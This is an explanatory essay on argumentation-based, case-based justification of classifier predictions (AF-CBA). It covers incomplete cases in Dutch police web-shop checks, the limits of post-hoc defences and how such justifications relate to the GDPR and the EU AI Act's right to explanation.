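The similarity method doesn't use tendencies, so it can't show a user which differences favour which outcome or detect that two decisions contradict each other. In informal discussions, the office's staff particularly valued being warned of inconsistent decisions. Inconsistency among the experts' decisions also limits what the accuracy figures mean, since a method that agreed with every decision would reproduce the contradictions.

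### When some facts are missing

The driving study filled blank fields with the healthiest value, because doctors usually leave a field blank when nothing is wrong. Police analysts who check suspicious web shops can't assume this, because a blank may only mean that nobody has looked yet. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, extend the a fortiori rule to such cases. They use this small case base:

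| | Trustmark | Terms and conditions page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | yes | yes | yes | 10 | trustworthy |
| Shop B | no | no | yes | 5 | fraudulent |
| Shop C | no | yes | yes | 2 | fraudulent |

A trustmark and a page of terms favour "trustworthy", while a fake payment option and complaints favour "fraudulent". A computer can look up the complaints and the trustmark, but someone has to start a payment to find out whether a payment option is fake.

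Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a page of terms and four complaints, and nobody has tested its payment option. Shop A had a fake payment option and more complaints, but was still classified as "trustworthy". This precedent forces the same outcome for the new shop whatever a test would show, so the analyst can skip the test. Odekerken and colleagues call such a case *stable*.

Another shop has no trustmark and six complaints. The computer found no terms but may have missed them, and the payment option is again untested. Whether or not the shop has terms, Shop C forces "fraudulent" if the payment option is fake, and no precedent forces either outcome if it is genuine. The payment option is therefore *relevant* and the terms are not, so the analyst should test a payment and needn't search for the terms.

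Checking every combination of values quickly becomes impractical, since six unknown features with six values each allow 46,656 combinations. If the values of each feature form a single order from worst to best, it is enough to check two combinations, one with the most favourable value of every unknown feature and one with the least favourable. If a shop must count as trustworthy even with the least favourable values, it must also count as trustworthy with any other values.

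The shortcut can fail when some values can't be ranked against each other. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) gives the example of a shop with many complaints, some retracted, and a shop with few complaints, none retracted. Neither record is clearly better, so the program may have to check many more combinations.

The Dutch police system for checking web shops uses a version of this method. In a sample of its advice in *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a shop seems trustworthy because its Chamber of Commerce and VAT numbers are valid, as they were for an earlier trustworthy shop. The advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment. In *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, Odekerken and Bex worried that analysts using the original design might rely on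 the computer too much and overlook its mistakes. Suggesting such checks also addresses that worry. Odekerken's 2024 account doesn't report how often the system's advice was correct.

Unlike the classifier built on AF-CBA, this system has no default outcome. If the precedents force neither outcome, its advice is "undecided", and the analyst decides. The analyst can then add the decision to the case base, where it may settle later cases. In the 2023 extension, the analyst can do this even if some facts are still missing. For example, if a working safe payment option is reason enough to trust a shop, the analyst can add the shop's case without knowing the number of complaints, and the case then serves as a precedent for any number. The system forbids this if the existing precedents would force "fraudulent" for some possible number of complaints.

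An analyst may also disagree with an outcome that the precedents force. Odekerken and colleagues then require the analyst to leave the new decision out of the case base, remove the precedents that contradict it, or correct the recorded facts of the old or new cases. This keeps the case base consistent, so no shop can have two forced outcomes. A telephone company could not maintain its data on which customers left in this way, because it doesn't decide those outcomes.

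## What the justification shows about the classifier, and what it does not

When the game itself decides a case, its winning strategy shows how it reached the decision. But if the proponent is defending another classifier's prediction, the strategy shows only how someone could argue for that prediction from past cases. It doesn't show why the classifier made the prediction, because the game uses only those cases.

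### A good defence for a bad reason

Peters and colleagues' example with Alice, the telephone customer who stayed, also includes Bob, who left. Receiving a gift, attending a recent event and logging in to the online profile favour staying, and a high-cost subscription favours leaving. Suppose that two new customers, Dana and Erik, have identical records:

| | Gift | Attended event | Logins | High-cost subscription | Outcome |
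|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | 3 | no | stayed |
| Bob | yes | no | 1 | yes | left |
| Dana | yes | yes | 5 | no | predicted to stay |
| Erik | yes | yes | 5 | no | predicted to leave |

The company's classifier ignores all four features and uses only the customer number, predicting that customers with even numbers will stay and those with odd numbers will leave. Dana's number is even and Erik's is odd. The case base leaves out customer numbers because nobody considers them relevant.

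The proponent defends the prediction about Dana by citing Alice. Dana is at least as strong a candidate for staying as Alice on every dimension, so the proponent has a trivial winning strategy and the game ends after one move. The game allows no stronger defence, even though the classifier based its prediction on the last digit of a number.

A sound classifier would probably also predict that Dana will stay, and the program would then print the same defence. The game takes only the predicted outcome from the classifier, so two classifiers that agree about Dana get the same justification. Preferences learned from a classifier's SHAP scores are an exception, but Dana's defence doesn't need any.

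Erik's defence is much worse. The proponent has to cite Bob, although Erik attended the event, logged in more often and has a cheaper subscription. None of Erik's features makes him more likely to leave than Bob, so the proponent can only claim that these differences don't matter. The opponent can also cite Alice, whose case forces the opposite outcome. Anyone who saw both defences would notice that the classifier had treated identical customers differently, but Dana sees only her own and has no reason to suspect this.

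Someone could easily expose the fault by resubmitting Dana's record with an odd customer number and watching the prediction change. The method already assumes that someone can observe the classifier's output for a given input, so this test is possible, but the game does not require it.

Models that rely on the wrong feature have done harm. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes an opaque model that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefits fraud. It was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. If the case base for such a model left out nationality, the proponent could defend a biased prediction with ordinary precedents, without mentioning nationality. If the case base included nationality and took the tendencies from biased labels, dual nationality would count in favour of "fraud", and the proponent could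 use it to make up for weaknesses in the accusation.

### Reasons that come after the decision

Judges, too, may give reasons that differ from what led them to a decision. In *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, Rotolo and Sartor (2023) recall that legal theory separates the *discovery* of a decision, which can involve intuition and tacit knowledge, from its *justification*, the reasons the court gives the parties and the public. They argue that describing the discovery can't replace a justification, because much of the discovery is unconscious and some of it consists of wrong turns that have no bearing on whether the decision is right.

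One of their examples is Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, in which the US Supreme Court held in 2022 that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. A *causal explanation* of the decision might point to the majority's political and religious commitments. A *rational reconstruction* would set out the doctrines about constitutional interpretation and the separation of powers that support the decision, and even someone who thinks the decision was wrong could write one.

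AF-CBA produces something like a rational reconstruction of a prediction. Rotolo and Sartor point out that reconstructing a decision this way means charitably assuming that it came from reasoned consideration of the facts and the law. That assumption is often fair to judges, partly because having to justify a decision can influence it. A judge who finds no convincing reasons for an outcome may change her mind. But a classifier has already made its prediction when the game starts, and the proponent will find a defence for any prediction. An organisation could still give the justification some influence over its decisions by refusing to act on a prediction if its staff reject the claims needed to defend it.

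Rotolo and Sartor describe justification for opaque systems as a parallel exercise meant to mimic the system's inference. Prakken and Ratsma's game doesn't attempt this, but their paper *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* discusses a method that does. The method, known as *twin systems*, pairs a neural network with a readable case-based system that works on the same data and takes its feature weights from the network. If the faulty telephone classifier had such a twin, nearly all the weight would fall on the customer number, which would reveal the fault. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that similar methods could supply weights for a later version of their game.

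### Reading the assumptions

The proponent has a winning strategy for every prediction, as long as there is a citable precedent and the rules allow empty replies. The effect on a user's confidence follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of being right after a win = odds before × P(win | right) / P(win | wrong).

The proponent wins with probability 1 whether the prediction is right or wrong, so a win doesn't change the odds that the prediction is right. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, it is also right for 80 per cent of the predictions that the proponent successfully defends. A trivial win can be some evidence that a prediction is right, because wrong predictions have trivial wins less often, but the difference was very small in the full telephone data.

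The useful part of the strategy is the list of claims that the proponent had to make. Take Charlie, whose record matches Alice's except that he received no gift. The game can be set up for either prediction:

| Prediction for Charlie | Precedent | What the user has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| stays | Alice | The missing gift doesn't matter. |
| leaves | Bob | The missing gift makes up for attending the event, two more logins and a cheaper subscription. |

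Someone who knows that gifts hardly affect loyalty can accept the defence of "stays". Someone who thinks gifts matter can reject it without accepting "leaves", which requires the gift to outweigh three other differences at once. They may conclude that two precedents aren't enough to decide the outcome.

A user sees only one of these rows, because the proponent defends only the outcome that the classifier predicted. The published illustration of Charlie's case adds moves that the formal rules don't include. When the opponent cites Bob, the proponent replies that Charlie doesn't have Bob's high-cost subscription, and the opponent answers that Charlie didn't get a gift. This exchange shows the user why Charlie's case differs from one with the opposite outcome.

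A user can also object to things the opponent in the game has to accept. Alice may be an exception, or her record may be wrong. The tendencies may be wrong too, since some people could be logging in to find out how to cancel. Each claim also implies something about other customers. If the missing gift doesn't matter in Charlie's case, then everyone who attended the event, logged in at least three times and has no high-cost subscription should stay, with or without a gift. A program could check this by counting how many such customers in the case base left.

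A successful objection has limited value for the user. A user who rejects the defence of the prediction about Erik has a good reason not to act on that prediction, but it may still be true. The objection also doesn't reveal that the classifier used Erik's customer number. To criticise the model as a whole, someone would have to collect many weak defences and look for a pattern.

### Rudin's objection

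The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, at least when the stakes are high, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. As Prakken and Ratsma present her argument, a system that explains a black box must predict less well than the black box, because otherwise people could use that system instead. The less accurate system may then lead users to distrust the black box's correct predictions.

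Prakken and Ratsma reply that their game makes no predictions of its own, so nobody can compare its accuracy with the classifier's. It produces arguments for the classifier's predictions and shows the assumptions they depend on. They add that researchers can only find out which approach is right by developing and testing each.

The reply meets the objection about a second, less accurate classifier, but users may still be misled. A correct prediction may need a weak defence, and a user who rejects the defence may also reject the prediction. Users may also accept a wrong prediction. Most of the wrong predictions about university applicants had a trivial winning strategy, so a user would have found nothing to object to.

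Rudin's proposal to use readable models instead also stands. A black box is worth defending if it predicts better than a readable model, but in Prakken and Ratsma's tests readable models came first or close to first on all three data sets. Those data sets are small, tidy tables of features, where readable models have an advantage that they may not have with images or text. But the game needs the same kind of data, with features that have names and tendencies.

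Some users can't choose the model, because they are customers of the company that owns it or are subject to its decisions. They can't follow Rudin's advice, although a public authority that buys such systems could insist on it.

An interpretable model also doesn't settle whether its predictions are defensible. Suppose a logistic regression predicts that a man will stay, partly because of his sex. Anyone can read the weight the model gives to sex, but that weight is no reason to think sex should count. Judging whether the prediction is defensible still takes an argument, and Prakken and Ratsma's game can be played about a readable model just as well as about an opaque one. Readable models are better for explaining why a prediction came out as it did, which the game does not do.

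### The classifier's own predictions as precedents

The standard version of AF-CBA needs the labelled training data, which is often unavailable. Peters and colleagues say that a company that keeps its model secret usually keeps the data secret too, and that the data behind an old classifier may no longer exist. They also mention cases in which employees could use the classifier but privacy rules kept them from seeing its training data.

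Their alternative is to build the case base from the classifier's earlier predictions. The classifier predicts an outcome for each new case, the proponent defends the prediction with precedents from the case base, and the case is then added with its predicted outcome. The method needs a few precedents for each outcome to start. After that, the case base grows with use and should come to resemble the population the training data came from.

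In the experiment, the researchers split the 7,032 telephone customers at random into two halves. They trained a classifier on one half and added the customers from the other half to the case base one by one, with the outcomes the classifier predicted for them. They did this three times with different splits and averaged the results. The classifier was right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for predicting that every customer stays.

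For comparison, they also calculated the results for 3,516 customers with their true outcomes. Without authoritativeness scores, these customers produced about 4,900 inconsistent forcings, and 2,435 of the customers had a trivial winning strategy. With the predicted outcomes, there were fewer contradictions, slightly fewer trivial wins and about the same number of best precedents. The small differences probably mean little. With the harmonic score, 2,529 customers with true outcomes had a trivial win, nearly 100 more than without scores. The score shouldn't affect this number, so the gap may be due to chance in the splits.

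Peters and colleagues conclude that the change has no serious adverse effects, but they don't measure whether the precedents are true. At 77 per cent accuracy, about 800 of the 3,516 outcomes in the new case base are wrong, which is partly why it contains fewer contradictions. If a customer left despite every reason to stay, the classifier is likely to predict "stays". This removes the contradictions that the customer caused, but it also replaces the true outcome with a false one.

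A conflict between one of these precedents and a new prediction does reveal something about the classifier. Suppose that Dana's predicted outcome is already in the case base when the classifier predicts that Erik will leave. Her case forces "stays" for him. Alice's case also conflicted with the prediction about Erik, but Alice might have been an exception. Dana's outcome and Erik's come from the same classifier, so either it uses a fact that the case base leaves out, as it does here, or it doesn't follow the tendencies. Anyone investigating the classifier would want to know about every such conflict.

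It is harder to decide which outcomes to use when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier predicts "stays" for everyone who pays by bank transfer. Ten earlier customers with identical records all paid by transfer, and eight of them left. The classifier predicts that an eleventh customer with the same record will stay.

| | True outcomes | Predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents for "stays" | 2 | 10 |
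| Counterexamples | 8 | 0 |
| Relative authoritativeness of a precedent for "stays", based on these ten | 0.2 | 1 |

The proponent wins trivially with either the true or the predicted outcomes, but with the true ones the opponent can at least cite the eight customers who left. If the precedents use predicted outcomes, they unanimously appear to support a systematic mistake, and each time the classifier repeats the mistake, it adds another precedent for it.

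Peters and colleagues leave open whether the precedents should carry true outcomes or the classifier's predictions. They see an advantage in predicted outcomes, which bring the justification closer to the classifier, and they insist that users must know which version they are looking at. The choice depends on what the user wants to find out. The user needs true outcomes to judge whether a prediction is likely to be true, or fair to the person concerned, while predicted outcomes are suitable for checking whether the classifier treats similar people alike. A telephone company could have both, because it eventually learns which customers left and can record that next to the classifier's predictions.

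### How people judge explanations from cases

All of this assumes that people can follow the defence and will object to its weak points. The papers on AF-CBA from 2022, 2023 and 2026 don't test that assumption, and the user experiment in Ratsma's thesis gave only a tentative result. Peters and colleagues wrote in 2023 that measures such as the number of best precedents give limited insight into how good a justification is, and that a thorough test would need a usability study.

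Prakken and Ratsma cite one empirical study of how people respond to different styles of explanation, which suggests that people may see a decision as less just when the explanation is based on cases. They point out that the study didn't test understanding, and suggest that case-based explanations may have scored lower because people understood them better. If so, the low score would reflect well on the method, since someone who understands that a decision rests on one loosely similar case ought to think less of it. But people may also object to being judged by what someone else did. Erik could understand that the company expects him to leave because Bob left, and still find it unfair.

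Counterexamples may cause their own difficulties. Prajescu and Confalonieri warn that examples from a different category can confuse users if the system doesn't compare the facts one by one and picks an unsuitable contrast. AF-CBA compares the dimensions only for the precedent that supports the prediction, so the user sees the counterexamples without such a comparison.

A good test of the justifications would give people a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without the justification, and measure whether it helps them tell which are right. Asking people whether they trust or like the justifications would be a poor test, because the proponent also wins when the prediction is wrong. Justifications that raised trust in all predictions equally would do harm.

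### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

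In a later case, an Austrian telephone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be an appropriate way to do this, but handing over the algorithm is not enough.

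A justification from AF-CBA would probably not meet this standard by itself, because the precedents are not part of the procedure the classifier applied. The one for Dana lists four features the classifier ignored and omits the only one it used. The company would mislead her by presenting it as an account of the decision. Changing her data and running the classifier again would come closer to what the court described.

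Under the judgment, the explanation must also enable people to challenge the decision, and precedents could help them do so. Erik could point out that he is at least as good a customer as Alice, who stayed, but he would need to see her record, which is personal data. If a company believes that an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, the judgment requires it to submit the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. A defence that quotes some 20 facts about another customer could easily raise this problem.

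The justification shows more about the classifier when the game is itself the classifier, because the winning strategy is then part of the procedure that produced the outcome. The company would still have to disclose how it chose the tendencies and preferences, and say when an outcome came from the majority-class default.

Prajescu and Confalonieri take a more favourable view of argumentation in general. They consider it the best fit for European law, because people can challenge an argument and because a model that has to produce arguments must reason in a structured way. The second reason doesn't apply to a defence constructed after the prediction, since the classifier never had to produce it. Their examples, such as a collision between a driver and a pedestrian, are disputes they modelled by hand, not outputs of a trained classifier. They acknowledge that testing in real courts still needs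 to be done.

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

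The article's starting date was 2 August 2026. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk were postponed until 2 December 2027 by an amendment adopted in the summer of 2026. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then. The GDPR may also change, since Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that a separate proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament.

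The game fits Article 86 better than it fits the GDPR, because Article 86 concerns decisions that people or organisations take with the help of a system's output. Suppose an official receives a prediction together with its defence, checks the precedent, accepts the claim about compensation and decides accordingly. The argument is then one of the official's actual reasons, and reporting it would be an honest account of the main elements of the decision. The explanation would still have to describe the classifier's role, including the fact that the opposite prediction would also have come with a winning argument.
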